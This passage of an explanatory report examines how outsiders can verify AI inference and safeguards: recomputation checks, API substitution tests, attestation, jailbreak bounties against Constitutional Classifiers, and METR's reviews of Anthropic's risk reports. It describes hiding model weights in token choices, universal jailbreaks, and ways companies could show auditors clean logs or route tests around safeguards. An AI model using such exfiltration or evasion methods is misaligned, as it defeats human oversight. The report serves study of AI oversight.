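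In tests on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. With 300 tokens, the method could detect that a provider had rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save money. Its accuracy score (AUC) for this was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When one of the models ran on a mixture of hardware, the standard version of the method couldn't reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

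The checker needs to test only a random sample of answers. If the wrong model writes 1% of answers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking an answer also takes less compute than writing it, because the copy can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times as efficient as writing it token by token.

The same check can reveal stolen data. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers, for example by choosing "big" to mean 0 and "large" to mean 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the company log every request, answer and seed, and that an isolated server rerun a random sample. The seed almost completely determines each answer, so the attacker has few choices that would pass. The paper estimates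 that about 2% of positions allow more than one token. If each of those allowed two, a 1,000-token answer could hide only about 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text.

For a model with 30 billion parameters, the detector limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information sent. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through about 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 1%, or fewer than 10,000 false alarms per million checks, while its introduction puts it at 0.01%, or 100 per million. The 0.5% limit assumes that the attacker can't alter the logs, predict which answers the company will check or get data out some other way.

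Outsiders can't use recomputation on Claude or GPT models because they don't have the weights. The company would have to run the checks itself or give an auditor access to the weights and seeds. Even for open models, many providers don't let customers choose the seed. Customers can set the temperature to zero instead, which removes the randomness. But a dishonest provider could then use the right model only for those requests.

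In principle, a provider could instead attach a mathematical proof that it ran the right model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token to produce such proofs for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, the proof for a 100-token answer would take about three days.

### Testing an API from its answers

Most customers see only the text returned by a provider's API, the interface for sending requests to a model. Statistical tests can compare this text with what the advertised model tends to write. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for example, ranks each API answer against typically about 100 answers to the same question from a trusted copy of the model. If the API is running the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test questions should look like ordinary traffic, or a dishonest provider could recognise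 them and send them to the advertised model.

Honest providers choose their own temperatures, add hidden instructions or discourage repeated words, usually without telling customers. A test that compares them with a single reference version may wrongly flag them for substituting another model.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test meant to separate these harmless differences from real substitution. The test scores how improbable each answer is under the advertised model, compared with that model's typical answers. It then adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores for the whole batch average zero, because a provider's settings tend to affect every answer. A substitute model affects only the answers it writes, and some of these remain at least three standard deviations too improbable. The test counts these answers and flags the provider if it finds more of them than a trusted copy produces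 under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The researchers tried the test on 26 services that they classed as honest. To imitate cheating, they mixed answers from substitute models into answers from the advertised one, so the detection rates don't come from providers caught in the act. With 200 requests, of which about 10% went to the main substitute, the results were:

| Advertised model and type of request | Main substitute | Chance of detection | Highest false alarm rate for an honest service |
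|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 400 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 100% | 6.9% |

The rank-based test and another older method detected none of the substitution in the short-answer settings when held to the same limit on false alarms for honest services. *API-TAIL* costs less than $0.16 in API charges per test.

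The test was weakest against the same older Qwen model served through the developer's own platform. With longer answers, it never detected this substitute when it handled 10% of traffic, even with 400 requests. A provider could therefore pass while using a substitute that the test is bad at finding. An honest provider can also fail. At a false alarm rate of 6.9%, weekly tests would wrongly flag an honest service three or four times a year, so a regulator should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

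*API-TAIL* also requires the advertised model's weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, which fingerprints models from their visible text alone. If the substitute model is already in its library, IRIS can also estimate what share of traffic the provider diverted to it. Such methods are suited to auditing what *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) calls shadow APIs, resellers that sell indirect access to other companies' models. An auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service.

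Checking the developer itself is harder. The experts who tested the imaginary company's model in March could save its answers and compare them with answers from May. That might reveal a new model, but it wouldn't prove that the company had given them the right one in March.

None of these text comparisons shows whether a blocking classifier is running. A good classifier lets ordinary answers through unchanged, so a service with its classifier switched off could pass every test for substitution. Detecting that failure requires sending a request that the classifier should block.

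### What attestation can miss

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. A classifier that understood only English would still pass attestation. If the software read its blocking threshold from a file that wasn't measured, an employee could raise the threshold until the classifier blocked nothing, without changing the hashes. A hash taken at start-up also can't show whether an attacker later took control through a bug in the approved software.

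An attestation covers only the machines that produce it, so it provides no evidence about requests that a reseller or a staff tool sends to other servers. Researchers have also broken trusted hardware by physically tampering with it, so customers still have to trust whoever controls the building.

Confidential computing can also make some safety work harder. PCC deletes users' data once it has answered, and it has no general-purpose logging. An AI company with the same design couldn't search last month's conversations for a newly discovered jailbreak. It could run classifiers inside the protected environment that pass on only serious cases. OpenAI has described a plan like this for ChatGPT, with a small team of vetted reviewers. But *private ai clouds are the future of inference* doubts that a company would keep the criteria for review narrow, and calls for providers to publish verifiable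 figures on how often messages leave the protected environment.

### What the leading laboratories offer

None of the leading AI labs appears to let ordinary API customers verify which version of its largest model they are using. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any confidential inference, which means running a model inside a trusted execution environment. Google and Amazon sell the necessary infrastructure, but their main AI services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, do not offer attested answers through their APIs.

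Google comes closest with Private AI Compute, which runs recent Gemini models on Google's own chips for features on users' devices. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced an extension that lets the system remember information across devices. Outside verification of the first release consisted of a design review by NCC Group (2025), which took 100 person-days and did not examine the underlying confidential computing platform. Google said it would add more attestation later. Users have an expert's opinion of the system as it was in 2025, but they can't check each release against a public log as Apple's users can.

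Apple's cloud models now draw on Gemini technology, so PCC shows that attestation can work for capable models at large scale. Anthropic has studied the idea too, and its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) introduced a research report, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, on protecting both users' data and model weights, but did not announce a product.

*Beyond Training* rates attested inference as "near-term" because the hardware is ready and companies mainly need to build it into their services. The paper estimates that companies could comply if a regulator required it within two to three years.

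## Measuring whether a safeguard is strong enough

A classifier can run on attested hardware, score every request and leave a complete log, and still let dangerous answers through because it doesn't recognise them. To find out how often that happens, testers have to send it dangerous requests. They measure how many of these the classifier misses, how many harmless requests it blocks, and how much work it takes a skilled person to get past it.

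### Missed requests and false alarms

A classifier's miss rate is the share of dangerous requests it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. A company trades one against the other when it sets the blocking threshold, since a stricter threshold catches more weapons questions but also blocks more questions from biology students. A classifier that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

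Suppose 100 of the imaginary company's 10 million requests are dangerous, and its classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It stops 95 dangerous requests, misses 5 and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of what it blocks is harmless. Customers will complain about the harmless requests it blocks, but the company will get no complaints about the five misses and can't identify them from its logs, so it has to estimate the miss rate using test requests that people have labelled in advance.

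Testers also need a rule for what counts as a miss, because an attack that gets past the safeguard may still produce a poor answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. A count of successful attacks would treat the two as equal. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, which could make such counts more informative.

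### What a run of clean tests shows

If a classifier stops every dangerous request in a test, its miss rate may still be above zero. Suppose the true miss rate is *p* and the testers send *n* independent requests. The chance that the classifier stops all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

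The upper bound on the miss rate is 1% after 300 tests with no failures, and 0.01% after 30,000. If the imaginary company receives 100 dangerous requests every ten days, a miss rate of 1% would let one through every ten days, and 0.01% would let one through about every three years. The true rate could be much lower than the bound. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

The test requests must be independent of one another. If testers write 300 questions and reword each one 100 times, they have 30,000 requests, but a classifier that recognises one version of a question will probably recognise most of the others. The 30,000 requests may therefore provide little more evidence than 300 would. The requests must also resemble those the classifier will face, including in the languages people use.

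### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* bound applies to requests drawn at random, but attackers learn from failed attempts and try something else.

Even an attacker who learned nothing from failed attempts could succeed through persistence. If a safeguard missed 0.01% of attacks, someone who made 30,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker could then reuse or publish the method that worked. The safeguard's miss rate against that method might be close to 100%, while its average miss rate over a random test set would barely change.

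Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. They reason that building a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs reliable, detailed help with most of them. Using a simplified model that treats the steps as independent, they estimate that partial protection at each step could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. A universal jailbreak removes that benefit because the attacker can use the same jailbreak at every step.

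thezvi objects to this focus on universal jailbreaks because a group may be stuck on only one or a few steps, and a single answer could then help it substantially. A classifier could withstand every attempt at a universal jailbreak and still give that group the answer it needed.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test, held in February 2025, of classifiers that block weapons topics. In the test, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got answers to all eight. Over the next two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week, so the weakness had been there from the start. If the company had stopped the test on the fifth day, it would have reported that nobody got answers to all eight questions.

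When attackers adapt, the effort they need to succeed is more informative than a failure rate. That effort also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the public test had an advantage over real attackers, because an automated grader quickly told them whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. But only people Anthropic invites can join its private bug bounty for weapons topics, and it asks experienced testers to apply. Few criminals will apply, and a foreign intelligence service can spend far more than any bounty pays.

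Test results also go out of date when the system changes. Retraining a classifier may fix one weakness and introduce another, so only new tests can show whether the old results still hold. Changing the main model can matter even if the classifier stays the same, because the new model may write answers in ways the classifier has never seen. If the new model is more capable, each miss is also more dangerous. In its report on the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, Anthropic separated its red-teaming of earlier classifiers from its tests of the versions it was about to release, and warned that the safeguards' effectiveness "may shift dynamically".

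### The first Constitutional Classifiers

To train a Constitutional Classifier, researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then generates examples of each kind for the classifier to learn from. Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their results are easy to confuse.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype in a bug bounty with rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though nine reached that level of detail on more than six questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded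 on more than five.

Results depended heavily on the choice of questions. At the half-detail standard, testers succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than 30. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. An assessor who tested only the classifier would have missed this fault, but customers would have been exposed to it.

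The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could hardly have offered it to customers.

The researchers then built a version that used less computing power and covered only chemical weapons, and tested it with automatically generated attacks. Without classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic reports that 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They also required 23.7% more computing power. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of weapons topics, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

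So human testers spent thousands of hours attacking a system that refused 44% of requests, but the 0.38% figure comes from a different system, which the testers in this study never attacked. Quoting the two results together would wrongly imply that they describe the same classifier.

### Later versions

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The oldest, which they call "last generation", uses separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The second uses a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. In the third, a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger one. The fourth replaces that first classifier with a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity, which reduces compute much further. Anthropic says the fourth system adds about 1% to the compute used.

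The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The range after each rate in the table is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the number of findings.

| System | Model it protected | High-risk findings | Test queries | Findings per 100,000 queries | Customer traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
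| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 0.038% |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 0.036% |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 0.050% |

The rates fall from top to bottom, which is encouraging, but the ranges overlap heavily. If the first and last systems were equally strong and their 14 findings had fallen at random across the queries, the last system would have had at most one finding about 15% of the time. The uncertainty is probably larger than this suggests, because testers send many related queries while working on one idea.

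Human testers in the bounty also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore did not mean that none existed.

### A fair test of "at least as robust"

Anthropic has promised classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, so an assessor must first decide which classifiers were the initial ones. They could be the prototype from 2025, the chemical-weapons version that needed less compute, or the classifiers that Anthropic deployed with ASL-3 in May 2025. The last reading is the most natural, since the promise is to maintain protections that customers' traffic already had. If the baseline were the prototype, a new classifier might have to match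 the robustness of a system that refused nearly half of all requests.

The published results can't settle the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues changed the protected model between systems, and from the third system onward they also changed the questions and the bounty's payment rules. They argue that changing the model had little effect on their first comparison, because the classifier mostly determines how robust a system is. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address the new questions, and Sharma and colleagues' results show that some questions are much harder than others.

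For a fair comparison, Anthropic would have to keep a working copy of the initial classifiers and pair them with the same main model as the new ones. It would set both to block the same share of harmless requests. The same testers, or testers of equal skill, would then attack both for the same number of hours, with the same questions, tools and rewards, ideally without knowing which was which. They would have to develop new attacks on each. Replaying old attacks would favour the new classifiers, because their developers may have trained them to stop those attacks.

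Testing both systems with equal effort would also make the statistics much clearer. Suppose testers sent 695,000 queries to each system and found 13 weaknesses in the old one and 3 in the new one. If the systems were equally strong, a gap at least that large in the new one's favour would occur only about 1% of the time. Anthropic would also need to choose a margin in advance, such as "no more than 20% worse", because no finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal.

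"As robust as the initial classifiers" is ambiguous about time. It could mean as hard to break today as the old classifiers were in 2025, or as hard to break as the old ones would be if someone attacked them today. Attackers have better tools now, so the second standard is easier to meet. A new classifier could meet it even if people got past it every day, as long as they would get past the old one just as often. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) promises to maintain the rigour of its protections but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This fits the second reading better. Under that reading, Anthropic could keep its promise while its customers' protection got worse.

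### Automated red-teaming against the bug bounties

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists bug bounties and other red-teaming as the way the company assesses its real-time classifiers. That same month, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method by 1 January 2027 that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. The method would focus on classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

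Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and announced it on 19 October, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). The company had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The system worked on the same eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, 24 combinations in all. It beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

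This is strong evidence that automated testing has overtaken the bounty, even though the 24 combinations are not independent. A method that works on one question often works on others, and successive classifiers may share weaknesses. But the comparison was demanding, because it matched one system against the best submission from any human participant for each combination.

However, Anthropic set the test, ran it and judged the result. It released no scores or margins with the announcement, though it planned a longer post. It also didn't say whether its system had advantages that outsiders lacked, such as knowledge of the classifiers' design or access to earlier bounty reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic reports on its own progress towards its roadmap goals and has said that falling short would reflect poorly on it. This gives the company a reason to declare success.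 But declaring that its system is better at attacking the classifiers also means admitting that they have weaknesses that hundreds of paid testers didn't fully exploit.

Beating the bounty may also be an easier test than it sounds. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report led thezvi to conclude that the UK government's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, so a comparison with the institute's testers would have been a harder test.

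The result makes older measurements of effort less reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the one serious weakness in their final system took 30 hours to find. If an attacker has software like Anthropic's, hours of human work no longer measure the effort an attack takes, and computing time may be a better measure. The same software would also make the fair comparison much easier. Anthropic could run it for two days against the initial Constitutional Classifiers and two days against the current ones, then publish both results.

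### Narrowing Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups cause harm.

When the classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback. A user whose harmless request is flagged then gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, which makes a very broad classifier more tolerable. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company described its launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline.

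On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. Its staff had rewritten the constitution to allow more harmless uses and describe them in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and give clinicians more help with their work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback.

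The change did not in itself break Anthropic's promise. The launch classifier blocked far more than the initial Constitutional Classifiers needed to, so Anthropic could remove much of that extra caution and stay above the baseline. A narrower classifier can even catch weapons questions better if it has better training examples. But tests of the launch classifier no longer showed whether the service met the promise, because many requests that classifier would have stopped now reached Fable 5.

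Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. It did not publish a miss rate or red-teaming results with the announcement. The 85% figure can't replace them, because it measures how much less often the classifier fires, not whether it fires on the right requests. If fallbacks fell from 10,000 a day to 1,500, the reduction would be 85% whether none or ten of the 8,500 newly allowed requests were dangerous.

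An assessor could start with the requests that the old classifier blocked and the new one allows. If biologists read a random sample of 3,000 and found nothing dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the dangerous share would be 0.1%, or up to eight or nine of the 8,500 requests a day. Because that bound covers only ordinary traffic, skilled testers would also have to attack the new classifier, particularly on topics close to its new boundary.

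They would also need to test the fallback model, which changed within two months. At launch, Fable 5 sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and by August it sent them to Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 in biology, but the safety of a fallback depends on how much help the weaker model can give.

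## Outside reviewers and what they can see

Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, tested it and decided which results to publish. Outsiders can check work like this, but they usually depend on the company for access and sometimes need its permission to publish.

### Types of outside review

In a security audit, an accountant or certification body checks whether a company's controls, or the way it manages them, meet a chosen standard. The auditor often works from a sample of internal records, as in a SOC 2 Type 2 audit. The company pays for the audit and normally decides who may read the full report, so the public may learn only that the company passed.

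A procedural review checks whether a company followed the steps in its own safety framework. The evidence is mostly paperwork with dates on it, such as approvals and test records.

Government institutes test the model itself by trying to get past its safeguards and measuring what it can do in areas such as hacking and biology. Taxpayers fund the institutes, but a company can often choose whether to let them test its model.

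Other reviewers read a company's argument that its models are safe enough and judge whether the evidence supports it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published several such reviews of Anthropic's reports. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

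| Type of review | Main evidence | Who pays | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit or certificate | Samples of internal records, settings and interviews | The company | Usually the company, for the full report |
| Procedural review | Approvals, test records and published reports | Usually the company | Depends on the contract |
| Test by a government institute | The model's behaviour | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement; the company may be able to withhold the model |
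| Review of a risk argument | The company's report, sometimes with internal data and staff interviews | Donors, in METR's case | Anthropic's rights have ranged from a full veto to limited redactions |

All of these reviews could miss the imaginary company's nine-hour classifier failure. An auditor might not sample 12 May, and an institute would probably notice only if it were testing that day. A procedural reviewer could check that staff had filed an incident report but might never learn of a failure nobody had recorded. Someone reviewing the risk argument would need to see the logs or hear about the failure from the company.

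### Anthropic and the UK institute

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models. Ruberry also describes growing concern about the lack of transparency around the US government's AI security framework. If testing moved entirely to the United States, it might be just as thorough, but outsiders could learn less about it.

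The loss of the institute as a tester is serious. In thezvi's view, the institute was much better than Anthropic's other channels at finding new jailbreaks. It had also reported an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

When companies can choose which models to submit, and to whom, published results cover only the models they were willing to have tested, so good results for those models are weak evidence about the others. None of this shows that Anthropic was avoiding a bad result.

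### How METR reviews a risk argument

METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), assessed whether Anthropic had shown that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the models take on their own. METR had access to redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions.

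In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

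METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A company could be right about the risk and still fail a framework's requirement for a strong argument, so METR's agreement does not mean that Anthropic's argument was good.

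### The two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026, ran to 186 pages. METR reviewed two of its chapters on very different terms.

The October review covered misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto all of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

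A review like this can find gaps in an argument but can't check the facts behind it. In the same chapter, Anthropic describes how it monitors its staff's use of its models, including automated reviews of transcripts and blocking classifiers. A reader can judge whether such monitoring would be adequate if it worked, but can't tell whether it was running in July.

The unused veto is only mildly reassuring. If Anthropic had vetoed a critical review, the public might never have known the review existed, so people can't tell from published reviews how often a company uses this power.

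METR had much more access for its November review, which covered the chapter on automated research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw data on training and computing power, as well as results from unreleased models. It also interviewed staff and read a private version of the Risk Report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI speeding up research. According to KSL, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could hardly have established that without the private data.

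Anthropic had no veto this time, but it could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. In a longer report on the acceleration, published the same day, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

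ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, but a weaker one for withholding findings that reveal how fast Anthropic is moving but not how. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was of that kind.

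### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

*AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which means making two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by that point, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

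METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. After considering other evidence, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3. These estimates describe October, so they don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July.

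Even with perfect data for July, people could disagree about what to count:

- **The baseline.** METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but AI was already helping with some research by then. If that help had made progress 10% faster, a rate of 1.9 times the baseline would be about 2.1 times the rate without AI.
- **The cause.** METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If only that part counts towards the threshold, 1.9 falls to about 1.7.
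- **The models.** Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.
- **The measure.** The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

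These choices alone can put the result above or below two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. Her conclusion, Anthropic's and the official review's "plausible" are three different answers to a question that seems to call for a number.

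METR's two conclusions are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to trigger precautions while the risk is still low. But they make a breach hard to prove. Anthropic itself judges whether the threshold has been crossed, and it can defend answering "no" as long as the measurements don't rule that answer out.

A rule for uncertain cases would help, such as the one OpenAI followed when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability. If Anthropic had used the same test for its research threshold, METR's October interval would have triggered precautions, because it includes a doubling. Such a rule would produce more false alarms, but the company would no longer benefit from poor measurements. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

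### The yearly procedural review

The yearly third-party review in Anthropic's policy covers procedures, not outcomes. The reviewer could establish whether the right executives approved a decision or whether a Risk Report came out on time. The review should find failures like the one in 2024, when Anthropic completed model tests three days late.

Anthropic would pass a check of procedure even with a weak classifier, as long as the right people approved it on the right date. The match-or-report rule falls somewhere between procedure and outcome. A reviewer can easily check that Anthropic keeps a list of deviations from its Risk Report, but would need records from the running system to tell whether the list is complete.

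Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of any such review. An unpublished review can still lead the company to fix problems, but it gives outsiders no evidence of conformance.

External review of a Risk Report's reasoning is separate, and the policy requires it only in narrow circumstances. METR criticized the February report in detail, but the next report won't necessarily get a similar review.

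### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access. Their job would include reporting incidents and verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. Their work would be closer to checking a running system than a review of a finished report would be.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company. They also need enough access and the freedom to publish, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

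Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or legally privileged information, and they generally can't see the models' architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic will usually try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

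METR could check a classifier's coverage despite the ban on customer data, since Anthropic could share request numbers, times and scores without the text of any conversation. Such a list would help more with this check than another interview about how the classifier works.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
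|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can challenge this publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could therefore block publication of that review. It has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights afterwards.

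The new terms are better for METR than those of either August review. Anthropic has given up its veto over findings about risks, incidents and practices, and can redact only narrow categories of information set in advance. In the November review, it could redact anything that wasn't public. McCandlish describes that review as separate from the embedded programme, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

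Reuters also reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. Both matter for finding deviations. For example, an employee may not mention a switched-off safeguard in front of a manager.

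### Grading how much a review can show

Anthropic's tiers are based on how much access a reviewer has. A reader also needs to know how much confidence a review deserves, and "independently reviewed" could mean either a few days with a document or months inside the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a system. The highest requires continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This is hard to achieve because a dishonest company could show reviewers a clean set of logs and hide another, or send the reviewers' test requests down a route where every safeguard works.

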